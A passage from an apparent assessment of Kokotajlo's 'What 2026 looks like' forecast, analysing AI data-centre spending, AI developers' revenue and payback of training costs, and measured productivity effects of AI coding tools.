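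Some of the spending pays for capacity that no customer needs yet. Data centres take years to plan and build, so companies commit far ahead, as Meta has with its leases in Louisiana and Texas. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, has said that for his company, "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting".

There is little sign, however, that finished capacity is sitting idle. Jassy said in October 2026 that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or more than 2 million a year, and that customers were taking the capacity almost as fast as it was installed. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said that demand still exceeded supply. Both executives have a commercial interest in saying so, but market prices support their claims. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of an hour on a GPU had risen about 30% that year. *The Epoch Brief*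 (2026) also finds that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

### How the companies pay for it

For most of the boom, the hyperscalers paid for their data centres with cash from their businesses. Amazon's results show how quickly that changed. The middle column is calculated from the other two, except in the first row, where it comes from the increase in purchases that Amazon reported for 2025.

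| Twelve months to | Cash from operations | Purchases of property and equipment, net | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $115.8 billion | $77.6 billion | $38.2 billion |
| December 2025 | $139.5 billion | $128.3 billion | $11.2 billion |
| March 2026 | $148.5 billion | $147.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| June 2026 | $161.4 billion | $169.0 billion | –$7.6 billion |
| September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | –$42.4 billion |

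Cash from operations grew by 45% over this period, but purchases nearly tripled. Amazon (2026) reported the highest operating margin in its history in the same quarter that free cash flow reached its low.

Profits can stay high because depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life. Alphabet's capex was $51.4 billion in the third quarter. If 65% of that went on assets that last six years and the rest on assets that last 25 on average, the annual charge against profit is only about $6.3 billion. The cash is spent straight away, but the other $45 billion reduces profits in later years.

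In June 2026, Epoch AI compared the five hyperscalers' cash from operations, which had grown about 23% a year since GPT-4's release, with their cash capex, which had grown about 70% a year. If these trends continue, the group's capex would overtake its cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet's would do so in early 2027, Meta's in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft's in 2028.

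Alphabet's and Meta's free cash flow turned negative sooner, at –$9.1 billion and –$2.1 billion respectively in the third quarter of 2026. One quarter can be misleading, and Alphabet's also included a European Commission fine and a large bill for chips it planned to sell. But according to Fitzgerald, the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft also fell over a longer period, from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026.

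Outside investors have begun to fill the gap. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). It has also issued a 100-year bond, and investors ordered ten times the amount on sale. Meta's long-term debt more than doubled to $58.7 billion in 2025, according to *AI Capex Arms Race* (Dubach). Meta plans to create a new class of non-voting shares in January 2027, partly to pay for investment.

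### Whether it is a bubble

S&P Global (2026) describes an investment boom as a cycle in which companies keep building until the return on the next investment no longer exceeds the cost of financing it, and then invest less for a time. Whether AI spending is a bubble therefore depends on the returns from new data centres, many of which have not yet opened.

Poleg finds in *Hyperscaler capex vs. revenue* that the five companies' capex has grown more than twice as fast as their revenue since 2021. This doesn't by itself show that they have overspent, because companies buy equipment before it produces revenue, but capex can't outgrow revenue indefinitely. Competition makes restraint difficult. If every company thinks as Pichai does, all of them will build, and their combined capacity can exceed what customers will pay for even if each decision seems sensible on its own.

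Dubach argues that existing chips could lose their value in less than the six years the accounts assume, because the cost of inference is falling by a factor of 50 to 200 a year. If so, the rent that owners can charge for older chips should be falling fast. But GPU prices rose in 2026, which suggests that cheaper inference has so far led customers to use much more of it. The shortage of chips may not last six years, and a surplus could quickly bring prices down.

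The case against a bubble rests mainly on current demand and the companies' finances. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year to $31 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gerut (2026), *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rose 48%. Customers had signed contracts for $578 billion of AWS services not yet delivered. The companies leading the boom are also very profitable, and American companies overall entered it with plenty of cash. S&P Global calculates that companies in the S&P 500 share index held cash equal to 3.3 times their annual capex in 2021, three times the ratio at the peak of the dot-com boom. They have been drawing down that cash since.

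A commenter on Epoch AI's capex analysis estimated how much investment the cloud business could justify. If revenue at the three largest cloud companies grows 30% a year, it will reach about $585 billion by the end of 2027. With a 35% operating margin and a three-year payback, that would justify about $615 billion of investment a year. But this includes profit from cloud services that run in data centres the companies already own. If only the last year's revenue growth is counted, the same method gives about $140 billion. Cloud revenue has been growing faster than 30% a year, which would justify more investment, but the result depends heavily on how much profit is attributed to the new data centres.

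Strong demand is also less reassuring if the customers are spending investors' money. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. A full data centre is a good investment only if the AI developers renting it earn enough themselves to keep paying. Meta has no large cloud business through which to rent out spare capacity, so it must earn its return mostly through advertising and its own AI products.

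On the evidence up to autumn 2026, companies don't seem to have already built too much. The larger risk is in the commitments for later years, which assume that demand will keep growing at about its recent rate. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding their compute faster than the industry as a whole, partly by taking a larger share of the industry's total. Once they can no longer increase their share, quadrupling their compute every year would require total AI capex to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

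### The stock market's rise and fall

Kokotajlo wrote that by 2026 there would be "loads of new AI-based products and startups" and that the stock market would be "going crazy about them". This was right for most of the period. NVIDIA's market value rose from about $500 billion in August 2021 to $5 trillion in October 2025.

Investors in private companies were at least as enthusiastic. Amazon recorded a gain of $16.8 billion on its stake in Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, and $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mainly from the same stake, in the second. These are gains on paper, but they show how much investors would pay for part of an AI start-up.

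Investor sentiment worsened in late October. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% on 29 October, their worst trading day ever, erasing $500 billion in market value. Amazon's fell about 7% after it reported results that evening. Capital spending was only part of the reason. Alphabet's search revenue had grown 12%, below the 15% analysts expected, and some investors feared that AI was drawing people away from search. Microsoft's shares had risen about 4% in late trading the day before, when it reported faster cloud growth and very large spending of its own.

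D'Innocenzio describes worries affecting the whole AI industry, not just Alphabet and Amazon, after its rush to build data centres and fill them with chips.

Kokotajlo did not predict a sell-off, and in his story the hype is still growing in 2026, but he never said it would last all year. The prediction holds up well, although it was easier to satisfy than one naming a share price or an index level.

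### Could the forecast underestimate a total it never gave?

Kokotajlo's "What 2026 looks like" does not mention data-centre spending, so it can't be said to have underestimated that spending for 2026. The sentence "Capital is pouring in" appears in a paragraph about chip fabs, and the only other reference to investment is to the "tons of VC money" that goes into start-ups in 2023. Hyperscalers indirectly pay for fabs when they buy chips, but the story doesn't describe them as the main investors.

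Kokotajlo's claims about the cost, length and chip use of the largest training run in 2023 imply a rough size for the AI chip industry. If chips last four years, a year-long run uses up a quarter of their life, so a $500 million run would need about $2 billion of hardware. If that was a tenth of the year's output, all the AI chips made in 2023 would be worth $20 billion. A $200 million run that used a third of output would imply only $2.4 billion. NVIDIA's main AI chips alone were actually worth about $29 billion that year. Kokotajlo probably never did this calculation, but his assumptions fit a smaller industry than the one that existed in 2023.

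The story's 2024 lull is also hard to reconcile with the figures for capital spending. The four largest hyperscalers increased their spending by about two-thirds that year, and by about two-thirds again in 2025. This is better evidence that the forecast underestimated investment than anything it says about 2026, because a pause during those two years would have left much less capacity by the end of 2025.

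The four companies' capital spending had already grown from about $24 billion in 2015 to $94 billion in 2020, or 32% a year. Extending that trend gives about $490 billion for 2026. Actual spending was about one and a half times that, so the surprise was far smaller than a comparison with the cost of a single training run would suggest.

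## AI company revenue and the recovery of training costs

In the 2023 part of *What 2026 looks like*, AI developers earn enough revenue "to recoup training costs within a year or so", even though the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

### The GPT-3 footnote

In a footnote, Kokotajlo supported the claim with an estimate by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, that GPT-3 was earning $120 million a year, about 20 times its training cost.

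The revenue figure is close to what GPT-3's usage would have earned at OpenAI's list price. The Hustle, a business newsletter, reported in early 2021 that the model was producing about 4.5 billion words a day. At 6 cents for 750 words, that comes to $360,000 a day, or $131 million a year. But OpenAI also sold smaller models at much lower prices. *OpenAI*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, which estimates private companies' finances, puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at only $36 million in 2021.

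The cost figure is better supported. *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* estimates that the training run cost $4.6 million, assuming 355 chip-years on NVIDIA's V100 at the lowest cloud rate found. Gwern's ratio implies about $6 million. Even with Sacra's lower revenue figure and the $4.6 million cost, OpenAI's annual revenue was eight times the cost of the run, enough to match it in about seven weeks.

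The footnote makes the 2023 claim look cautious. A model that costs $200 million to $1 billion is roughly 30 to 170 times as expensive as GPT-3 was. Revenue had to grow only 2- to 8-fold from Gwern's figure, or 6- to 28-fold from Sacra's, to cover that cost in a year. Kokotajlo therefore allowed for costs to grow much faster than revenue.

### The chatbot market

The day after posting the story, Kokotajlo added a note predicting that the chatbot market would grow faster than the roughly 30% a year analysts projected. The note cites 2021 estimates that put the market at about $2 billion worldwide and $420 million in China.

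There is little evidence for 2022, the year in which he placed the note. ChatGPT came out on 30 November, and OpenAI's annualised revenue rose by about $160 million over the year, according to Sacra. That would have added only 8% to a $2 billion market. In 2023 OpenAI's annualised revenue rose by a further $1.8 billion, far more than 30% growth would have added to the whole market.

At 30% annual growth, the chatbot market would reach $7.4 billion in 2026. OpenAI alone took in $10 billion in the third quarter that year. Analysts in 2021 would not have counted all of this as chatbot revenue, because businesses also use OpenAI's models to write code and run their own products. Sacra puts the enterprise share of OpenAI's revenue at more than half. Half of the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 is still about $11 billion, so the prediction was right by a wide margin.

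### Three tests of payback

Whether a developer has recouped its training costs depends on which revenue and which costs count. There are at least three reasonable tests:

- Run test: a model's revenue covers the cost of its final training run.
- Model test: a model's gross profit, meaning its revenue minus the cost of serving its users, covers everything the developer spent on creating it.
- Company test: the cash a company receives from customers covers all its spending, including work on the next model.

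Suppose a model earns $1 billion in revenue and costs $500 million to serve. Developing it cost $600 million, including $100 million for the final training run. The model passes the run test because its revenue is ten times the cost of that run, but it narrowly fails the model test because the $500 million left after serving costs doesn't cover development. If the company is also spending $2 billion on a successor, it fails the company test badly.

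A company can spend more than it brings in for years even if every one of its models pays for itself. For example, it might spend $1 billion on a model that makes a gross profit of $2 billion the following year. If it spends $4 billion on the next model that same year, it runs $2 billion short. Investors may be willing to cover the gap, but only while they believe the next model will pay for itself too.

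### GPT-4 in 2023

GPT-4, released in March 2023, is the natural test case. OpenAI has not published monthly revenue for the period, but there are three useful reports:

- In spring 2023, OpenAI's revenue was running at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to Woo and Efrati, in *OpenAI’s Losses Doubled to $540 Million as It Developed ChatGPT*.
- In August it was earning $80 million a month, according to Taylor (2023), in *ChatGPT creator OpenAI is reportedly earning $80 million a month*.
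- At the end of the year its run-rate was above $2 billion, a figure that Collier used in her interview with Kokotajlo.

If the spring figure was $300 million a year, joining these points with straight lines gives OpenAI about $780 million in revenue from mid-March to December. Adding two and a half months at the December rate brings the total for GPT-4's first year to about $1.2 billion. This rough estimate includes revenue from older models.

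GPT-4 easily passes the run test. OpenAI's chief executive said it cost more than $100 million, and recovering $100 million within a year would have taken only about 8% of the company's revenue. GPT-4 almost certainly brought in much more than that, because access to it was the main reason to pay for ChatGPT. If the run had cost $500 million, in the middle of Kokotajlo's range, GPT-4 would have had to bring in 42% of the revenue, which is still plausible.

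The model test is much closer. OpenAI lost about $540 million in 2022, twice as much as the year before. Woo and Efrati attribute the loss to the cost of training models and to hiring from Google, and The Decoder's *OpenAI lost $540 million in 2022 developing ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) links it to developing both products. The loss is an imprecise measure of GPT-4's development cost because it includes unrelated work and leaves out spending that revenue covered and work done in other years.

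To earn $540 million in gross profit, GPT-4 would have needed, for example, to bring in three-quarters of the $1.2 billion in revenue at a gross margin of 60%. OpenAI has not published either number for 2023. GPT-4 had slightly more than a year to recover its training cost, because OpenAI did not release its successor, GPT-4o, until May 2024. Revenue was also still growing quickly during that time. GPT-4 may well have recovered the cost, but nobody outside the company can tell.

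OpenAI very probably did not recover its training costs from revenue. Taylor suggested that $80 million a month might be enough to make up for the previous year's loss, and it would have been if OpenAI's costs had not risen. In 2024, the company's compute for training, research and inference cost about $5.8 billion, while its run-rate rose from $2 billion to $6 billion over the year, which suggests revenue of around $4 billion. According to The Decoder, Altman had suggested privately in 2023 that OpenAI might try to raise $100 billion, so he evidently did not expect customers to pay for everything.

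| Test for GPT-4 | Cost to cover | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Run test | Over $100 million | Passed, probably within months |
| Model test | Perhaps $540 million | Uncertain |
| Company test | All OpenAI's spending, including on later models | Very probably failed |

Kokotajlo's footnote compares revenue with the cost of training alone, so he most likely meant something like the run test, and by that standard he was right. Collier also counts the claim as correct, comparing the revenue run-rate of over $2 billion with training costs of "$100 million-plus". Her ratio of about 20 to 1 happens to match the footnote's, although it compares the whole company's revenue with the cost of one model.

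### Revenue from 2023 to 2026

The first table gives run-rates, which are the only figures available for most of the period. The OpenAI figures up to July 2026 come from Sacra. The Anthropic figures for 2023 to 2025 are round numbers from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has described revenue as growing about tenfold a year. The figure for May 2026 comes from Fortune (2026).

| Date | OpenAI run-rate | Anthropic run-rate |
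|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $2 billion | About $0.1 billion |
| End of 2024 | $6 billion | About $1 billion |
| End of 2025 | $20 billion | $9–10 billion |
| May 2026 | – | $47 billion |
| July 2026 | $40 billion | – |
| End of September 2026 | About $50 billion | – |
| End of November 2026 | About $50 billion | – |

Recognised revenue is what a company records for services it has actually delivered in a period. The figures for 2026 are:

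| Period | OpenAI revenue | Anthropic revenue |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion |
| April–June | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| July–September | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Nine months | $22.4 billion | $33.3 billion |

OpenAI's run-rate at the end of September was more than twice its revenue since January. The run-rates are also less precise than they look. If OpenAI earned a twelfth of $40 billion in July and a twelfth of $50 billion in September, its revenue for the quarter should have been about $11 billion, not $10 billion. This may be because the company bases some run-rates on its latest few days or weeks.

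OpenAI and Anthropic also count sales through partners differently (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue when a customer buys Claude through a cloud provider, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. If the partner keeps $20 of a $100 sale, Anthropic's method gives $100 in revenue and OpenAI's gives $80.

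Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If these companies kept 20% of those sales, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would be about $15 billion under OpenAI's accounting method. They would have to keep more than 80% for Anthropic's revenue to fall to OpenAI's level, so Anthropic almost certainly had more revenue.

### Anthropic's accounts

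On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has accounts up to the end of June, and Anthropic added unaudited third-quarter results in an amendment a week later. The table combines the two. Adjusted profit excludes pay in shares and non-cash charitable gifts.

| | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion |
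| Operating loss | $693 million | $567 million |
| Adjusted operating profit | $1.6 billion | About $2.5 billion |
| Net loss | $80.7 billion | $23.3 billion |

Anthropic's revenue in the first half was 14 times as high as a year earlier, and its operating loss fell by two-thirds, from $2.1 billion. Most of the improvement came in the second quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports an operating profit of $974 million for that quarter, which implies a loss of about $1.7 billion in the first quarter.

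Compute costs explain much of the change. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic had less than 70 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing infrastructure in the last quarter of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, it had $11.6 billion of revenue and spent $5.6 billion, or about $2.08 of revenue per dollar. In the third quarter, its compute and infrastructure spending reached nearly $10 billion, and revenue per dollar fell to roughly $1.70 if the two spending figures cover the same costs. According to Rijo, $5 billion of short-term compute caused the return to an operating loss.

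In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's customers paid enough to cover both its current models and the development of new ones, even with heavy research spending. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash, compared with an outflow of $1.5 billion a year earlier. After $482 million of capital expenditure, its free cash flow was about $3.45 billion.

Anthropic may not repeat its good half-year. Its capital expenditure was small because it rents most of its computers, but Tully reports that it now plans to buy some of the chips itself, which would move a large cost to the start of a project. Growth also slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

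Still, Anthropic has used up little of its investors' money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion on hand, while Tully puts its cash and short-term investments at $122 billion. By these figures, the company used a net total of roughly $10 billion to $20 billion to build a business with billions of dollars in monthly revenue.

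OpenAI, by contrast, had an adjusted operating loss of $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $10.9 billion in the third, even though its revenue rose by almost half between the two quarters. It spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, down from $2.50 in the second. More than three years after GPT-4 came out, OpenAI was still far from passing the company test.

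### Why Anthropic reported an $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was about five times its revenue. An accounting charge on convertible notes made up $72.4 billion of the loss, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If a company values its notes at market prices, it records a larger loss the more its shares rise, because the notes become more valuable. Suppose an investor lends $1 million and can exchange the loan for shares currently worth the same amount. If the shares rise fivefold, the note is worth about $5 million. The company then records a $5 million debt and a $4 million loss, although it has not paid anyone.

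Existing shareholders bear a cost because the noteholders end up owning a valuable part of the company, but this doesn't reduce the money available for compute or salaries. Mowshowitz also points out that the notes had in effect already converted to equity, so Anthropic won't have to repay them. Amazon's large paper gains on its Anthropic stake during this period come from the same rise in Anthropic's value.

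The other $8.3 billion of the net loss includes the $693 million operating loss. The rest must have come from further items outside the company's operations. The operating result and the cash flow are much more useful than the net loss for judging whether customers cover the cost of AI.

### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic's commitments for future years are enormous compared with its current revenue. Several totals are in circulation because they cover different things:

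| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $630 billion | Seven infrastructure contracts in the October filing |
| $441 billion | The 70% of those contracts that Anthropic can't cancel |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase and lease commitments in the November amendment |
| $150–175 billion | Estimated further compute payments, not included in the $895.4 billion |

The last two figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year, so the $895.4 billion in commitments equals about 13 years of revenue. The part of the seven contracts that it cannot cancel alone equals six and a half years of revenue.

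The payments are spread over many years, and Anthropic would not need all that capacity at its present size. But its income is much less certain than its bills. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. The five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, so it presumably can't count on keeping them.

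Kokotajlo's payback claim compares revenue with the cost of a training run that the developer has already paid for. By 2026 the larger financial risk came from reserving compute years before developers knew how much revenue it would bring in.

### How revenue forecasts compared with results

Early forecasts of AI revenue were mostly too low. In August 2023, Taylor reported that OpenAI was on track to earn $1 billion over the following year. That was little more than its monthly revenue at the time multiplied by twelve. OpenAI's run-rate passed $2 billion within four months, and even if growth had stopped in December, revenue for the twelve months would have been about $1.8 billion. The analysts who predicted in 2021 that the chatbot market would grow 30% a year were even further off.

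OpenAI's own forecasts for late 2026 were too high. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026), the company reported a revenue run-rate of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the run-rate did not grow over the next two months and that quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections.

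OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was still almost three times that of a year earlier, so this was hardly a collapse. But it shows the risk of assuming that the growth of 2023 to 2025 will continue indefinitely. A company that rents compute based on a forecast of $70 billion in revenue has a serious problem if it earns $50 billion.

Kokotajlo's payback claim implies only a minimum 2023 revenue, perhaps $200 million to $1 billion, for the developer of one of the largest models. OpenAI's revenue that year was probably between $800 million and $900 million, near the top of this range. For 2024, he expected the hype to fade and the chatbot audience to grow more slowly, which is hard to reconcile with a tripling of OpenAI's annualized revenue. For 2026, he wrote only that AI assistants would provide "all sorts of lucrative services".

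### Circular payments

Some of the money invested in the AI boom returns to the investors as revenue. A cloud provider might invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which then spends the money renting the provider's chips. The provider reports $10 billion of sales that it has, in effect, paid for itself. Critics argue that such deals make demand for AI look stronger than it is.

In this example, the cloud provider's revenue is inflated but the AI developer's is not, because an investment isn't a sale. The developer's revenue is inflated only if its investors or suppliers also buy its products, or if it sells to start-ups that depend on the same investors. The objection therefore applies more strongly to the sales of cloud companies and chipmakers than to the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

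Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* traces several of Anthropic's deals through other companies' filings. SpaceX provides Anthropic with computing capacity for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. In another deal, a company has bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom, which helps Google design and produce the chips, guarantees $29 billion of it.

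In the chip deal, Broadcom is helping to finance purchases of its own product. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could owe billions of dollars for chips whose sale had looked like ordinary demand. The SpaceX deal's headline figure of $1.25 billion a month implies tens of billions of dollars in future revenue, but less than $4 billion of that is guaranteed under the contract's notice period.

OpenAI's suppliers depend far more on investors' money than Anthropic's do. OpenAI's customers covered only about 48% of its adjusted costs in the third quarter of 2026. Investors had to fund the rest, including much of what OpenAI paid its suppliers. Anthropic's customers more than covered its cash spending in the first half of the year, including its cloud bills.

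Anthropic's customer base also limits how much of its revenue could be circular. Tully reports that 11,900 businesses were each paying it more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. Amazon, Google and Microsoft handle nearly half its sales, but the buyers on their marketplaces are largely other businesses. Even if its five largest customers were all investors or suppliers buying products they didn't need, three-quarters of its revenue would still come from other customers.

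The smaller customers are harder to assess. Many are start-ups that pay for AI with venture capital, and some would close if they could no longer raise money. Their payments are real revenue for Anthropic or OpenAI, but they may not last. Neither company has published how much of its revenue comes from profitable businesses.

If a quarter of both companies' revenue was circular, which is probably too high for Anthropic, they would still have taken about $42 billion from other customers in the first nine months of 2026. That is more than 20 times the size of the chatbot market that Kokotajlo described in 2021.

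## Measured effects on workers and firms

OpenAI and Anthropic together took in almost $56 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so customers evidently find AI useful. *What 2026 looks like* predicted that in 2026 AI assistants would finally work for "various serious economic tasks", and that the losers would include workers "whose jobs were automated away". Sales figures can't confirm or refute either prediction, because they don't show what customers accomplish with AI or which workers they stop employing.

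Speeding up a task doesn't necessarily raise output or reduce jobs. If a developer spends 30% of the week writing code and AI makes that twice as fast, the developer saves 15% of the week, enough to do about 18% more work. The employer gains less if colleagues must spend longer checking the extra code, and very little if customers don't want more software. The employer needs fewer developers only if output per developer grows faster than demand for software.

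### How many people use AI

OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023, 300 million in December 2024 and more than 800 million in October 2025. By September 2026 it had 1.2 billion weekly users in all. Kokotajlo was right that his forecast had been too low, but "billions" was probably an exaggeration when he said it, unless he was adding up the audiences of several chatbots and counting many people more than once. His prediction that chatbots would already have won over most of their likely users in 2024 was much further off, since ChatGPT's weekly audience roughly tripled in about a year.

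In *Firm Data on AI* (February 2026), Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but the executives' own use was light. They averaged 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter of them did not use it at all.

Software developers are far ahead of other workers in adopting AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 70% of developers using AI daily in 2026. Software development also leaves detailed records of who changed what and when, so most of the best evidence on productivity comes from it. The results may not carry over to other work, where people have adopted AI more slowly and mistakes can be harder to find.

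### Randomised trials

Early trials found large time savings on small, self-contained tasks. In a 2023 experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, access to ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on short writing assignments by about 40%. Trials with programmers found speed-ups of 21% to 56%. In the trial with the 56% result, developers were asked to build a very basic web server, a task that had probably appeared many times in AI models' training data.

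*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested developers on real work instead, in a trial at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the developers defined the tasks beforehand, they could not make AI look productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces or writing longer code.

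The developers expected AI to cut their time on the tasks by 24%. Economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning experts 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%.

Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to every setting. The developers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code and had high standards for accepting changes. Fewer than half of the developers had previously used Cursor, the main AI tool in the trial. More generally, people can be badly wrong about whether AI saves them time, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask them.

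METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and newer tools. The table compares the results. A negative number means tasks took less time with AI.

| Developers | Period | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February–June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original group | From August 2025 | –18% | –38% to +9% |
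| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | –4% | –15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI helped. METR considers both results unreliable, mainly because the developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. One said they avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

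The trial therefore left out many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. The drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged people from taking part. Time had also become harder to measure, because developers worked on other things while an AI agent was running. Even so, the shift from a slowdown to a probable speed-up within a year makes the 2025 result a poor guide to the tools of 2026.

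### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues usually review before merging it.

He and colleagues followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this came from AI, they compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output per developer by 46%.

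That figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it. Two stricter methods give an average increase of only about 14% to 18%, and neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues believe these methods understate an effect that grows with experience. In the main analysis, pull requests rise by about 12% when a developer starts using AI, but most of the gain comes later, as use accumulates.

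The extra pull requests seem to have been real work, although a target like this can encourage people to inflate the count. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes per developer rose faster than the total. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the increase.

The company's spending on Claude Code, its main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. The April rate works out to about $19 per pull request, which is small compared with an engineer's pay.

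A larger cost fell on the people checking the code. The total number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of reviewers rose by only half, so each had about twice as many to handle. The company relied increasingly on automated review:

| Share of pull requests | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | About 39% | About 21% |
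| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality. This is only a rough test, because a poorly designed change can stay in a program for years before anyone reverses it. Reviewing also teaches engineers how their colleagues' code works, and approving a change without comment probably teaches them less.

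The gain also depended on the age of the code. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022, but by only an estimated 12% in older ones, which was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Established companies often have a lot of old code, so they may benefit less. He and colleagues regard the company as closer to a best case than a typical one, because its engineers could use AI without spending limits and its managers encouraged experiments.

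### From code to software that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They combined the developers' public activity with internal Microsoft data on who had adopted which AI tools. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the adopter's own year might have been using AI privately.

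The table gives estimates for developers who adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete tasks on their own. A commit is a saved bundle of related code changes, and a release is a finished version of a program.

| Stage of work | Output after adopting AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
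| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of software development combines the previous stage's output with human effort. How much AI helps depends on how easily one input can replace the other (the elasticity of substitution), which they estimate at 0.25, a low value.

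A simplified version with one stage shows what this means. If code *C* and human effort *H* matter equally, output is:

output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(–1/3)

The exponent of –3 follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 – 1) / 0.25 = –3. If *C* and *H* both start at 1 and AI raises *C* to 2.8 while human effort stays the same, output rises to 1.24. Even with unlimited code, output can't rise above 1.26. Faster code-writing soon stops helping unless people also become faster at deciding what to build, reviewing changes and preparing releases, or AI takes over some of that work.

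Coordination can also take up time. Scientific American describes engineers helping co-workers whose AI-written programs were incomplete, and core open-source developers dealing with more low-quality submissions. In both cases, the person using AI saves time partly by passing work to someone else, so adding up individual time savings overstates the gain to the group.

Demand is another limit. Demirer and colleagues examined the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, with sharp increases at Apple and Chrome and little change on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a larger share of them did not attract even a modest number of users. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to discover them.

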